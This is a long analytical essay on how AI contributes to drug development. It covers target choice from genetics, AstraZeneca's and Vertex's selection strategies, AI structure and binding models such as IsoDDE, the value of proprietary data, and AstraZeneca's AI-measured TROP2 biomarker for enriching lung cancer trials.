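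Genetics also produces far more leads than drugs. In type 2 diabetes, two recent large studies raised the number of linked genes from 217 to 862. Leaving out genes also supported by single-gene disease, marketed drugs target one of the original 217 and two of the 645 new ones. They target four of the 19 genes that cause single-gene forms of diabetes or related syndromes. So roughly one in 300 genes identified by association studies alone is a proven target.

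Many of the others may be poor targets, but companies have tried very few. Minikel and colleagues estimate that only 1.1 percent of all genetically supported pairings have ever reached human trials. When genetic evidence did prompt a project, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the genetic discovery, and approval came after 21. This is probably the best argument for using AI to choose targets. If it helped companies act on a good lead within two or three years, it would save about a decade, several times the length of the discovery stage. But the drug would still have to go through trials, and the company would first have to identify which of the 862 genes was a good lead.

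### AstraZeneca's five Rs

AstraZeneca changed how it chose projects before today's AI tools existed. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and identified five things that most affected success:

- the right target, with good evidence that it drives the disease
- the right tissue, meaning that enough of the drug gets to where it has to act
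- the right safety, with a margin between the useful dose and a harmful one
- the right patient, the kind most likely to respond
- the right commercial potential

The company calls this its 5R framework and began using it in 2011. The share of its drug candidates that completed phase 3 rose from 4 percent in 2005–10 to 19 percent in 2012–16, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018).

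That is nearly a fivefold improvement, and hardly any other large company has published similar figures. They are not comparable with the 6.7 percent industry rate, because the company starts counting earlier, when it names a candidate, and stops before the regulator's decision. But 19 percent is still good, since on the Citeline figures about 7 percent of the industry's candidates get from the start of phase 1 through phase 3, and that share would be lower if it were counted from when the candidate was named.

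It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from better targets, because AstraZeneca changed five things at once. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the company also started from a bad period, when it brought more compounds than average into late-stage trials but more of them failed. Some recovery was likely whatever it did. The article adds that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that new biology would be a better test.

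The time periods are also a problem. Human trials alone take most of a decade, so a candidate named in 2012 could hardly have finished phase 3 by 2016. The 19 percent therefore probably combines the pass rates of different drugs at different stages, as the industry's 6.7 percent does. AstraZeneca's own researchers did the count, led by the head of the unit they were measuring.

Other companies have since adopted similar rules. Frank David, an industry adviser quoted in *Yes We Can* (Shaywitz, 2024), says that all drug companies' ways of choosing projects are now "cousins of AZ's 5Rs". But the industry's success rate has fallen from about 10 percent to under 7 percent over roughly the same period. The move to harder diseases may be hiding a benefit from the rules, or companies may have been quicker to adopt the framework's terms than to apply its rules strictly.

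### Vertex's sandbox

Leiden argues that most companies lack discipline. When he joined Vertex in 2009, it had spent two decades on 20 research programmes and produced only one breakthrough product, which a rival's better treatment made obsolete two and a half years later. He and his colleagues examined why drug development failed so often and found that scientists had generally made drugs that hit their targets, but the targets were wrong, which he compares to throwing five bull's-eyes in a row at the wrong dartboard.

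Vertex then restricted itself to what Leiden calls a "sandbox", a set of diseases with validated targets. It applied the same rule to acquisitions, and turned down interesting science that didn't fit. The headline of his article gives the resulting success rate as above 70 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for the industry.

If Vertex's 70 percent were the share of candidates entering human trials that won approval, it would be about ten times the industry average and more than four times the 16 percent estimated above for drugs with genetic support. Validated targets alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so it matters what Vertex is counting.

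Vertex's chief executive, Reshma Kewalramani, gave a more detailed count at an investor conference in January. She said the company had taken seven new disease areas into human trials since 2018 and had positive proof of concept in six (Vertex, 2024). That is 86 percent, but the figure differs from the usual success rate in two ways.

First, proof of concept is an early sign, before phase 3, that a drug does what it should in patients. For one kidney drug, the evidence was a 48 percent fall in urine protein in 13 patients, according to BioCentury's *Vertex gets first big homegrown win outside CF with VX-147 kidney data*. If Vertex's drugs then did only as well as the industry's in phase 3 and in regulatory review, the 86 percent would shrink to 43 percent by approval, which would still be excellent.

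Second, Vertex was counting disease areas. Vertex's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2024, describes a policy of taking several compounds from each programme into early trials and continuing with the best. If Vertex tried three compounds in each of the seven areas, and one compound succeeded in each of six areas, it would have six successes from 21 compounds, or 29 percent. Both ways of counting would be legitimate, but Leiden's headline compares Vertex's figure with industry figures that are generally based on individual drugs.

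Seven disease areas is also a small sample, and some of Shaywitz's readers suspected luck. One argued that among 200 small and medium-sized companies, chance alone would give one of them a high success rate over ten years, and everyone would then admire it. The Citeline figures, in which about 13 percent of candidates get through both phase 1 and phase 2, allow a rough check. With one compound per disease area, an average company would have about a 1 in 31,000 chance of succeeding in at least six of seven areas, so luck would be an unlikely explanation even among 200 companies. With three compounds per area, the chance rises to about 1 in 120, and one or two of the 200 would succeed by luck.

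The second calculation overstates the chance of succeeding by luck, because it assumes that the three compounds fail independently. If the target is wrong, all three will fail. Vertex's record is therefore probably better than chance, but how much better depends on the number of compounds, which its count of disease areas leaves out.

### How much comes from cystic fibrosis

By early 2025 Vertex had seven approved medicines, five of them for cystic fibrosis. All five act on CFTR, a protein that is defective or missing in people with the disease. The other two were a painkiller and a gene-editing treatment for the inherited blood disorders sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia. In February, Vertex (2026) forecast revenue of about $13 billion for the year, with at least $500 million (about 4 percent) of that coming from products outside cystic fibrosis.

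Cystic fibrosis is close to an ideal case for choosing a target, because faults in one known gene, CFTR, cause it. Once the first CFTR drug had worked, both genetics and an existing medicine had validated the target, so each later drug carried less risk. The five medicines all confirm the same good choice of target, so they are not five independent successes.

The new strategy can't have led to that choice either. According to PharmaVoice, Vertex defined its strategy in 2012, the same year that regulators approved its first cystic fibrosis drug. One of its researchers had worked on the project for 17 years when a later combination produced good late-stage results in 2017, so the work must have begun around 2000, when the company was running the broad research operation that Leiden criticises.

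Vertex's later work in other diseases is the better test. The gene-editing treatment and the painkiller both won approval. A drug for IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, has produced phase 3 results, and the FDA was due to decide on it by 30 November, according to Vertex's *Phase 3 RAINIER Results Supporting Best-in-Class Potential of Povetacicept in IgA Nephropathy* (2026). Vertex has also had setbacks in alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited disease with a well-understood genetic cause. A validated target improves the odds of success, but a company still has to make a drug that works on it.

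Vertex uses its sandbox to select for more than good targets. It says in its annual report that it looks for laboratory tests that predict results in patients, for biomarkers, and for diseases with a quick route to approval. Each of these would raise the success rate even if the targets were only average.

### Whether Vertex's record counts against AI

Leiden's article is about choosing targets, while his complaint in the *Wall Street Journal* was about AI firms that had failed to find a usable drug among Vertex's own compounds. He argues that chemistry is rarely why drugs fail, and he considers the choice of target the main problem. If so, AI's failure at chemistry is weak evidence about whether it could help choose targets.

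His colleagues are more positive. In BioCentury's *Beating the odds by sticking to the serial strategy*, Altshuler calls AI "a game changer" but sees it as one more tool, which can help with several of the "500 things you have to do right" but not others. Vertex also pays for outside help with genetics. On 18 November, four days before Leiden's article appeared, Genomics Ltd (2026), an Oxford company that analyses human genetic data, announced that it had extended its eight-year drug discovery collaboration with Vertex. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Genomics, Vertex extend drug discovery alliance in $220m deal* values the deal at $220m.

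Some of the best evidence for Leiden's strategy also depends on machine learning. Minikel and colleagues used it to decide which gene a DNA difference pointed to, and drugs did better when the model's confidence score was higher. So Vertex's record supports the view that target choice matters a great deal, but it isn't evidence that AI can't help choose targets.

Vertex succeeds partly by refusing to work on diseases without a validated target. This raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes to cure most diseases soon, because someone must first find targets for the diseases Vertex avoids, with or without AI. Those diseases have the least data, and a ranking of possible targets is most likely to be wrong for them.

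Even after a company validates a target, it may not find a molecule that can act on it in the way needed. A Vertex scientist told Pharmafocus, in *Industry Insight*, that most targets with strong support from human biology are "incredibly tough to crack". Some have no obvious pocket for a small molecule to fit into. Others need a drug that makes a protein more active, which is usually harder than blocking it.

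## Designing and screening molecules

A company that has chosen a target still needs a molecule that acts on it, but there are far too many possible molecules to try them all. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI*, gives an estimate of 10^60 possible compounds, more than the number of stars in the observable universe. The invented company with the lung drug screened 200,000. Even a model that is only fairly good at predicting which compounds will work could be very useful, because it would let chemists consider many more compounds than they could make.

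### The design cycle

Chemists design a batch of compounds, make them, test them, and use the results to design the next batch. AI can help with most of these steps.

In the lung example, the chemists first need to know the enzyme's shape. A model predicts it from the order of the amino acids that make up the protein. The chemists then look for a pocket where a small molecule could sit and stop the enzyme from working.

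The chemists can search a digital library of compounds for molecules that fit the pocket. A speaker on the radio programme Science Friday said AI can search many billions of molecules very quickly for those whose shape fits. The chemists can also use a generative model, which designs new molecules instead of choosing from a list.

Other models estimate how tightly each proposed molecule would bind, whether it is likely to be toxic, how fast the liver would break it down, and how hard it would be to make. A molecule that binds very well but takes 25 chemical steps to produce may not be worth making. The chemists make perhaps 50 of the best and test them on the enzyme and on cells. They feed all the results, including the failures, back into the models so the next round starts with better predictions for that family of molecules.

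Small scoring errors matter a great deal when the library is large. Suppose it holds a billion compounds, and 10,000 of them would block the enzyme. A model that recognises 90 percent of the blockers and wrongly accepts only 0.1 percent of the rest would pick 9,000 blockers and about a million useless compounds, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its picks would work. The chemists can make only a few hundred compounds, so they need the model to be right about the ones it ranks highest.

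A model's average accuracy is a poor measure of how useful it will be. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, points out that two models can have nearly the same overall score even though one is better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other is better at rejecting bad ones. He thinks companies should judge a model by whether it changes decisions in a real project, such as which compound to make next.

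Molecule design is still one of the parts of drug development best suited to AI. According to Shaywitz, Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, argues that AI improves quickly when feedback is fast, accurate and cheap. Laboratory binding tests come close to providing such feedback. A chemist can learn within days or weeks whether a prediction was right, while someone predicting whether a drug will slow dementia may wait years.

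### What AlphaFold and its successors supply

AlphaFold 2, the version that won its developers a Nobel prize, predicts a protein's shape but not which molecules would fit its pockets or how the protein changes shape when a molecule binds. Some pockets are hidden until a molecule opens them.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the shape of a protein together with other molecules, including possible drugs. A chemist can see where in the protein's pocket a compound would sit and which parts of the compound would touch the protein. However, the predictions are less accurate for proteins and compounds unlike those in the training data. This is a serious weakness for drug companies because new kinds of drugs often target unfamiliar pockets.

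A picture of a compound in its pocket also doesn't show how tightly it binds. Chemists measure this by the concentration at which the compound occupies half of the target molecules, known as the dissociation constant or K_d. A lower K_d means tighter binding. A typical first hit might have a K_d of 10 micromolar, while a good drug might need 10 nanomolar, which is a thousand times lower. The binding energy depends on the logarithm of this number:

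ΔG = RT ln K_d

Here R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole in the predicted energy makes the predicted K_d wrong by a factor of about five. Two compounds that look almost identical in the pocket can differ by more than that.

In 2025, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2, an open-source model that predicts binding strength as well as shape. Chemists had usually relied on slow physics simulations to estimate binding strength, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

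The most advanced system with published results is IsoDDE, which Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in February. The company tested it on pockets and compounds chosen to be unlike the training data, and in the hardest group it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. It also produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets. It beat the best physics simulations at predicting binding strength, even though those simulations start from a structure measured in a laboratory and IsoDDE doesn't need one.

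IsoDDE can also find hidden pockets. For 15 years, researchers thought that cereblon, the protein that thalidomide acts on, had one main pocket where a drug could bind. Experimenters recently found a second, hidden one. IsoDDE located both in seconds from the protein's sequence alone. This was an easier test than finding a pocket nobody has seen, but chemists need this kind of help with targets that have no obvious pocket.

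Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who is building open versions of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that IsoDDE was "a major advance". He was most impressed by how well it handled unfamiliar molecules, which he called the really hard problem. But Isomorphic shares the system only with its partners, so outside scientists can't find out where it fails.

Chemists have to decide whether to trust particular predictions. The computational scientist Peter Coveney told Scientific Computing World that AI models can fit almost any data, but that nobody can currently assess how reliable their predictions are for new inputs. IsoDDE's results suggest that average accuracy on new inputs is improving fast, but a chemist choosing 50 compounds would still want to know which predictions are unreliable.

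### Why a molecule that binds is not yet a drug

A ligand is a molecule that binds to a target. Shaywitz notes that public databases contain more than a million ligands with known biological effects, while there are only thousands of marketed drugs. So AI could add millions more ligands without adding many medicines.

A drug must also dissolve, resist breakdown in the liver, reach the right tissue, avoid affecting other proteins and be safe. Improving one property often worsens another. For instance, adding a greasy chemical group can make a molecule bind more tightly but dissolve less well. Miles Congreve, Isomorphic's chief scientific officer, compares the traditional process to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, according to Lichtenberg.

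Better binding predictions have limited value because a compound must meet other requirements too. Suppose it must meet six, including tight binding, and has a 50 percent chance of meeting each. If the chances are independent, 1 compound in 64 will meet all six. If AI predicted binding perfectly, so that chemists made only compounds that bind, this would improve to 1 in 32. The chemists would need to make half as many compounds, but 31 out of 32 would still fail. To do much better, they would also need good predictions of the other five properties.

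Those predictions are harder because the data are scarcer and often misleading. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper that Andreas Bender led and Shaywitz co-wrote, gives an example from a study of bitter compounds. The researchers used a statistical method to find the chemical features that best separated bitter compounds from others, and it picked out pieces of sugar rings. Many bitter natural compounds happen to carry sugars, so the sugar usually isn't enough to explain the bitterness, and removing it might not improve the taste.

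Anyone who has tasted sugar might doubt that result. The same kind of mistake is much harder to notice in a model that predicts liver damage, because a chemist may have no intuition about which features make sense.

### How much time AI saves

Stenlund reports that Novartis estimates it could save up to two years of a four-year early stage. The estimate covers animal testing as well as chemistry. Two years is the maximum, so the typical saving would be smaller.

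Novo Nordisk told Reuters that AI had cut the number of design rounds for a new molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. If the rounds follow one another, the total falls from about 64 weeks to 12, a saving of about one year. Reducing the number of rounds would save about 40 weeks by itself, while halving their length would save about 32. If each round still involves the same number of compounds, Novo's chemists also make about 60 percent fewer of them.

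The remaining four weeks per round are probably mostly laboratory work, which a better model can't do. Robert Plenge, research chief at Bristol Myers Squibb, said his company's next step is to connect its models to automated laboratories. He also said that one of the company's drug candidates for sickle cell disease would not exist without AI. If so, AI helped the company find a molecule it would otherwise have missed, a benefit that counts of months saved don't include.

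Anthropic has reported similar gains. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines. Udinmwen's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026) reports that in one project, scientists using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made components of a cancer therapy 70 percent smaller and increased cell activity tenfold. Anthropic also writes that it will have to improve Claude further to realise AI's potential in medicine.

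Some estimates of the time saved are hard to reconcile. In January, Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, suggested that AI could eventually cut five years from the average discovery timeline, but the company's later estimate was for a stage that takes only four years in total. She may have been including the research that leads to a target, which can take many years. The two-year figure is easier to use because the company specified what it is shortening.

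These comparisons also set recent projects against older ones, because no company is likely to run the same project twice, with and without AI. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better laboratory equipment or easier targets. Still, the estimates from Novo and Novartis are reasonably consistent, since a year saved in the design rounds would be half of Novartis's maximum of two years. Novartis also hopes to shorten the whole path from 12 years to 8 within a decade, and at least two of those four years would have to come from later stages.

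### Leiden's test of about 50 AI firms

Leiden's test at Vertex seems to contradict all this. The company had about 50 AI firms work through its dataset of some 10,000 drug compounds, and none developed a drug that worked, according to 金融界. This was his basis for saying AI doesn't work on its own.

Vertex used fifty firms, so one bad supplier can't explain the result. But Leiden and Vertex have not said publicly when the firms did the work, which tools they used, what Vertex would have counted as a working drug, or how human chemists would have done with the same data. Each of these could change what the result means.

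The date matters because the tools have improved quickly. If most of the firms did their work before 2024, they didn't have AlphaFold 3 or anything like IsoDDE, so their failure would be weak evidence about what AI can do now.

It is also unclear what Vertex asked the firms to do, because 东方财富网 reports only that they analysed the compounds. They may have had to find a drug among the 10,000, or been free to use the data to design new molecules. If they had to choose from the list, it may not have contained a drug, especially if Vertex's own chemists had already taken the best compounds. All 50 firms would then have failed however good their software was. The 50 failures are not independent pieces of evidence, because every firm had the same data.

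"Drug" is also ambiguous. If Leiden meant an approved medicine, success would have required years of human trials, which most candidates fail. If he meant a drug candidate, the result is much worse for the AI firms, because many of them offer to produce candidates.

The most important omission is a comparison with human chemists. In the lung example, 300 of 200,000 compounds blocked the enzyme at least weakly. At that rate, 10,000 compounds would include 15 that did, and the chemists had to make 1,500 variants before they had a drug candidate. A team of excellent chemists who could only study a list of 10,000 compounds might well have produced nothing either.

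The test showed that giving an AI firm a set of compounds was not enough to get a medicine back. That is good evidence against any firm that promised otherwise, and if 50 firms had promised Leiden that, he was right to be annoyed. But the test is weak evidence about whether AI helps chemists who can make and test what it proposes, which is how Novo Nordisk and Bristol Myers Squibb use it.

Several AI-designed molecules have reached human trials. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, and many others cite rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for pulmonary fibrosis. It has completed a phase 2 trial, and the newsletter Diving into Genetics and Genomics describes it as AI-discovered from end to end. The newsletter also lists two antibodies, ABS-101 and GV20-0251. ABS-101, which Absci first gave to people in May 2025, was the first antibody designed from scratch by AI to enter human trials.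 GV20-0251 is an AI-designed cancer antibody that acts on a target found by AI. Santoro (2026) writes that 2026 is the first year in which a sizable group of AI-designed drugs reaches phase 3.

So AI can help produce molecules good enough to test in people. But people at these companies also chose among the proposals, made the molecules and ran the experiments, so this doesn't refute Leiden. By early November the FDA had not approved any drug designed entirely by AI, according to 金融界. Isomorphic, despite its impressive software, had not begun a human trial by December, Newsroom America reported. Its president, Max Jaderberg, has called laboratory work "humbling".

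### Why drugmakers value their unpublished data

Drug companies have tested compounds for decades and published only part of what they found. Scientists are more likely to publish successes, while a company's archive also records the compounds that didn't dissolve, damaged liver cells or did nothing. A model needs both kinds of result. If 900 of the 1,000 published compounds it's trained on bind to their targets, it may predict that nearly everything binds.

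A company's data may also be more consistent. Shaywitz warns that results from different laboratories can look comparable even when the laboratories measured different things. Seemingly identical experiments, with the same cell type and concentration, can give different results in different laboratories. So 50,000 toxicity results from one laboratory that never changed its method could be more useful than a million collected from published papers. Drug companies also have results from animals and patients, which a software company couldn't generate quickly however much it spent.

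But the archives have biases of their own. Chemists often make hundreds of variants of one promising molecule, so 10,000 compounds may contain only a few dozen distinct ideas. The archives also reflect the targets the company happened to work on. A model trained on such data would probably do well on similar projects and worse on new ones, where a company needs the most help.

Biological data are messier still. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the science writer Derek Lowe, who says researchers don't know how to clean up and categorise data from cells for AI, or even whether anyone can.

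Scientists also disagree about how much private data has helped so far. After the IsoDDE announcement, Diego del Alamo of Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had made extensive efforts to get access to drug companies' unpublished protein structures, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from those structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is making similar gains with public data. If Corso is right, the drug companies' advantage in predicting structures and binding may not last. Their records of toxicity and patient outcomes would be harder to replace.

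Drug companies mostly try to use AI companies' models without giving away their data. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Novo Nordisk wants to become "the world's most AI-driven healthcare company" and will use Anthropic's research software, Claude Science. Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it works with nine of the ten largest drug companies (pharmaphorum, *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc*, 2026), but Novo and Sanofi both told Reuters that they don't let Anthropic train models on their proprietary data.

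Isomorphic, which has partnerships with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, builds separate versions of IsoDDE that use different data sources, including versions for work with partners. Bristol Myers Squibb and Lilly are investing in their own AI computing systems. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* links this investment partly to the need for secure access to private data.

Companies can also train a model together without showing each other their data, a method known as federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the changes in the model's internal numbers to a coordinator, which combines them and returns an improved model to everyone. Lilly's TuneLab platform uses this approach. Small biotech companies get models that Lilly trained on its own research data, and they use their own data to help improve those models.

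Money is another obstacle to sharing data. A company that invents a molecule can patent it and keep most of the profit, but if it pays for a better toxicity dataset and shares it, its rivals benefit too. Shaywitz therefore sees a role for disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies that fund such work jointly. They would have to agree on how to run the experiments and who pays. Federated learning keeps each company's results secret, but if two companies measured toxicity differently, the shared model would still be trained on both kinds of measurement.

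## Finding the patients a drug is likely to help

A drug can act on the right target and still fail its trial if it helps only some of the patients who take it. Suppose half the patients in the invented lung drug's trial have a form of the disease in which the enzyme plays no part. They will gain nothing, so the average benefit will halve and may be too small to distinguish from chance.

Companies try to avoid this through enrichment, which means limiting a trial to patients who are likely to respond according to a biomarker. AI can help create the biomarker and find enough patients for the trial. A biomarker can fail to predict who will respond even when the software behind it works perfectly, while recruitment software mostly has to read medical records accurately.

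### How many patients enrichment saves

Statisticians make a trial large enough that it will probably detect the benefit they hope for. When a trial compares the average result in two equal groups, each group needs this many patients:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

δ is the drug's average benefit, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary even without the drug. z₁ depends on the significance level, which limits the risk of a false positive. It is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5 percent level. z₂ depends on how likely the trial should be to detect a real benefit. It is 1.28 for a 90 percent chance.

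Suppose the lung drug raises the volume of air a patient can breathe out by 100 millilitres, and the standard deviation is 200. Then δ/σ is 0.5 and n is about 85, so the trial needs 170 patients.

If only half of patients respond and the company enrols everyone, the average benefit falls to 50 millilitres. The formula divides by the square of the benefit, so n roughly quadruples to 337, and the trial needs 674 patients. With a test that identifies the responders, the company could screen about 340 people and enrol 170 of them.

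The rarer the responders are, the more a test saves:

| Share who respond | Patients enrolled without a test | Patients enrolled with a test | People screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 674 | 170 | 340 |
| 25% | 2,690 | 170 | 680 |
| 10% | 16,812 | 170 | 1,700 |

No company would enrol 17,000 people to test a lung drug of this kind. Without a biomarker, a drug that helps one patient in ten would fail, so the main value of enrichment may be in helping such drugs succeed in trials. Enrichment can't help if a drug has the wrong target and works in nobody.

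These numbers assume that results vary equally in every group. Results would vary a little more among unselected patients on the drug, because some gain 100 millilitres and others gain nothing, but allowing for that only raises 337 to 347.

The assumption that the test is perfect matters much more. If the test correctly classified 80 percent of responders and 80 percent of non-responders, a fifth of the enrolled patients would still be non-responders. The trial would need 264 patients, and the company would have to screen 528 people to find them. If the test were no better than chance, the company would have to screen 1,348 people to enrol 674, the number it would need without a test.

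### How a model produces a biomarker

Many good biomarkers need no AI. A laboratory can look for a particular mutation in a tumour's DNA, or measure how much of one protein the tumour makes. AstraZeneca and its partner Hutchmed measured a protein called MET to choose patients for Orpathys, a lung cancer drug that acts on it. After an early look at phase 2 results, they raised the amount of MET a tumour had to have. In August 2026 they announced that Orpathys and a second drug had beaten chemotherapy in a phase 3 trial, both in survival and in the time before the cancer grew, as Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca touts Enhertu, Orpathys dual lung cancer wins amid bispecific failure* reports.

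AI is useful when a pattern is too complicated for a person to see or too tedious to measure. A model can learn from past patients' gene data which combinations of active genes went with a good response, then score new patients. It can do the same with the size, shape and texture of tumours on scans. It can also measure thousands of individual cells on a slide of tumour tissue, which no pathologist has time to do.

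A model built on hundreds of measurements from only a few hundred patients will nearly always find some pattern that fits, even if only by chance. Researchers therefore have to check a biomarker on patients whose results they didn't use to create it.

They also need a comparison with another treatment. People with slow-growing tumours tend to do better on any drug, so a model that detected slow tumours would appear to predict success on a new drug, but it would not help in choosing between that drug and the old one. A biomarker is useful for enrichment only if the new drug's advantage over the old one is larger in patients who test positive than in those who test negative.

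### AstraZeneca's TROP2 test

AstraZeneca and the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo sell a cancer drug called Datroway. The drug is an antibody that carries a poison and attaches to TROP2, a protein on tumour cells. The poison can kill the cell only after the cell pulls the antibody inside.

The amount of TROP2 on the cell surface, an obvious biomarker, has not worked for drugs of this type, according to pharmaphorum's *WCLC*. One difficulty is that most tumours have the protein. *Innovative use of therapeutic antibodies in lung cancer*, a 2026 review, found some TROP2 in 82 to 91 percent of non-small cell lung cancers, which make up most lung cancers.

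AstraZeneca's test instead measures where in the cell the TROP2 is. A laboratory stains a slice of the tumour so that TROP2 shows up, then scans the slide. A deep learning model finds the tumour cells and separates each one's outer membrane from its interior, the cytoplasm. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the model learned to do this from slides that pathologists had marked up by hand. The software then measures how dark the stain is in each part and calculates a ratio for every cell:

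ratio = membrane / (membrane + cytoplasm)

A low ratio means that much of the cell's TROP2 is inside, which may be a sign that the cell readily pulls in the protein and any drug attached to it. Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca outlines AI-enabled TROP2 biomarker strategy for Daiichi ADC* explains that a tumour is positive if at least 75 percent of its cells have a ratio of 0.5585 or less. The AI only does the measuring, and the prediction comes from a rule with two cutoffs, which makes the test easier to check than a model that goes straight from a picture to a score.

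AstraZeneca tried the test on tissue from TROPION-Lung01, a phase 3 trial that compared Datroway with docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy, in 604 people whose lung cancer had come back or spread after earlier treatment. The trial did not require patients to have a particular biomarker, and its overall results were modest. Median progression-free survival, a surrogate endpoint that measures the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, was 4.4 months on Datroway and 3.7 months on docetaxel, according to the review *Efficacy and Safety of Antibody-Drug Conjugates for Lung Cancer Therapy*. Median overall survival was 12.9 months on Datroway and 11.8 months on docetaxel, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

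The benefit also varied with the type of cell in the tumour, according to another review, *Antibody drugs conjugates in non–small cell lung cancer*. In nonsquamous cancers, median progression-free survival was 5.5 months on Datroway and 3.6 on docetaxel. In squamous cancers it was 2.8 and 3.9 months respectively, so Datroway may have been worse. The companies applied for US approval for nonsquamous patients only, but withdrew the application in November 2024 after the FDA resisted it, according to Oncology Pipeline's *Astra looks to confirm Datroway's turnaround*.

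Two months before that, AstraZeneca had presented biomarker results that looked much better. Among patients on Datroway, those who tested positive for the biomarker had a median of 6.9 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 2.9 months for those who tested negative, according to ILCN's *Analysis of Membrane-Bound TROP2 in TROPION-Lung01 Underscores Seminal Advance in Lung Cancer*. That gap could exist because positive patients have slower cancers, so the comparison with docetaxel is more informative. In positive patients, Datroway cut the risk of progression or death by 43 percent relative to docetaxel, according to BioSpace's *AstraZeneca, Daiichi Sankyo Turn to AI to Explain Phase III NSCLC Miss*. The reduction across the whole trial was 25 percent.

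Those two percentages allow a crude estimate of how negative patients did. If about 60 percent of patients were positive, and the tested patients were typical of the trial, negative patients had a risk roughly 10 to 15 percent higher on Datroway than on docetaxel. This suggests that nearly all of the benefit went to positive patients.

### How far to trust the result

AstraZeneca did not plan this analysis before the trial. *Novel Computational Pathology-Based TROP2 Biomarker for Datopotamab Deruxtecan* (2024), the company's own announcement, calls it exploratory. Medical Xpress reports that the researchers used a subgroup of the same trial to choose the cut-off that best separated patients by progression-free survival. Choosing the best of many cut-offs makes the result look at least slightly too good, because the chosen value, here 0.5585, partly fits chance variation in that trial.

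Missing samples are another weakness. The test gave a result for only 352 of the 604 patients, or 58 percent, according to OncLive's *TROP2 Membrane Ratio Effectively Predicts Dato-DXd Outcomes in NSCLC*. Reassuringly, those 352 resembled the full group in most, but not all, respects.

Part of the biomarker's success may also come from tumour type, which a pathologist can identify without AI. Squamous tumours responded badly to Datroway, and only 44 percent of them were positive, compared with 66 percent of nonsquamous tumours, so a test that merely tended to pick out nonsquamous tumours would have looked fairly good. Tumour type can't be the whole explanation, though, because positive patients also did better on Datroway than on docetaxel in an analysis of 221 people with nonsquamous cancer and no mutation that existing drugs target.

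The results in other patients are mixed. *Abstract 357P*, an AstraZeneca-sponsored analysis, found a trend in the same direction in a small number of Chinese patients. The biomarker failed to predict benefit in people whose tumours have a mutation in the gene EGFR. Flaherty (2026), in *Dato-DXd Confers Clinical Benefit Regardless of TROP2 NMR Status in EGFR-Mutant NSCLC*, reports on 68 such patients who took Datroway on its own. Tumours shrank substantially in 40 percent of the biomarker-positive patients and 56.5 percent of the biomarker-negative ones. Median progression-free survival was almost identical, at 5.8 and 5.7 months.

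Jacob Sands of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who led that study, said the finding was not unexpected, because EGFR-mutant cancer is biologically distinct and AstraZeneca had tuned the biomarker on patients without such mutations. That explanation is plausible, but the same thing would happen if the original result had been partly luck, and 23 negative patients are too few to settle the question. The data are compatible with a risk in positive patients between 47 percent lower and 72 percent higher.

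Datroway has won approvals without the test. The FDA approved it in 2025 for EGFR-mutated lung cancer after earlier treatment, so an ordinary gene test already helps identify lung cancer patients for Datroway, which the AI test has yet to do. In July 2026 the European Union approved it for a form of breast cancer, and the approved use doesn't mention a TROP2 test. In the breast cancer trial, patients on Datroway lived a median of 23.7 months, five months longer than those on chemotherapy, according to AstraZeneca's *Datroway approved in EU for TNBC*.

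### The trials now testing the biomarker

In January 2026 AstraZeneca and Daiichi Sankyo began TROPION-Lung17, the first phase 3 trial to enrol only TROP2-positive patients. It will compare Datroway with docetaxel in about 400 people with nonsquamous cancer, measuring survival and progression-free survival, according to Daiichi Sankyo's *TROPION-Lung17 TROP2 Biomarker Directed Phase 3 Trial of DATROWAY Initiated in Patients*. The test, which the two companies are developing with Roche, is still investigational. The FDA has given it "breakthrough device" status, which speeds up review but doesn't mean that the test works.

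With enrichment, the trial needs a third fewer patients than TROPION-Lung01 enrolled. But if 66 percent of nonsquamous tumours are positive, the companies will have to test about 606 people to find 400, almost exactly as many as took part in TROPION-Lung01. If the test again gave a result for only 58 percent of patients, they would need samples from more than 1,000. That rate should be higher this time because the trial requires a tumour sample from the start.

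TROPION-Lung17 can show whether Datroway beats chemotherapy in positive patients, but not whether the biomarker made the difference, because it has no negative patients to compare them with. A larger trial, AVANZAR, can show that. It assigned 1,350 people with previously untreated lung cancer to either Datroway plus two other treatments or a standard combination, and it balanced positive and negative patients between the groups. If Datroway's advantage is much larger in the positive patients, that will be good evidence for the test, because AstraZeneca set the cut-off using a different trial.

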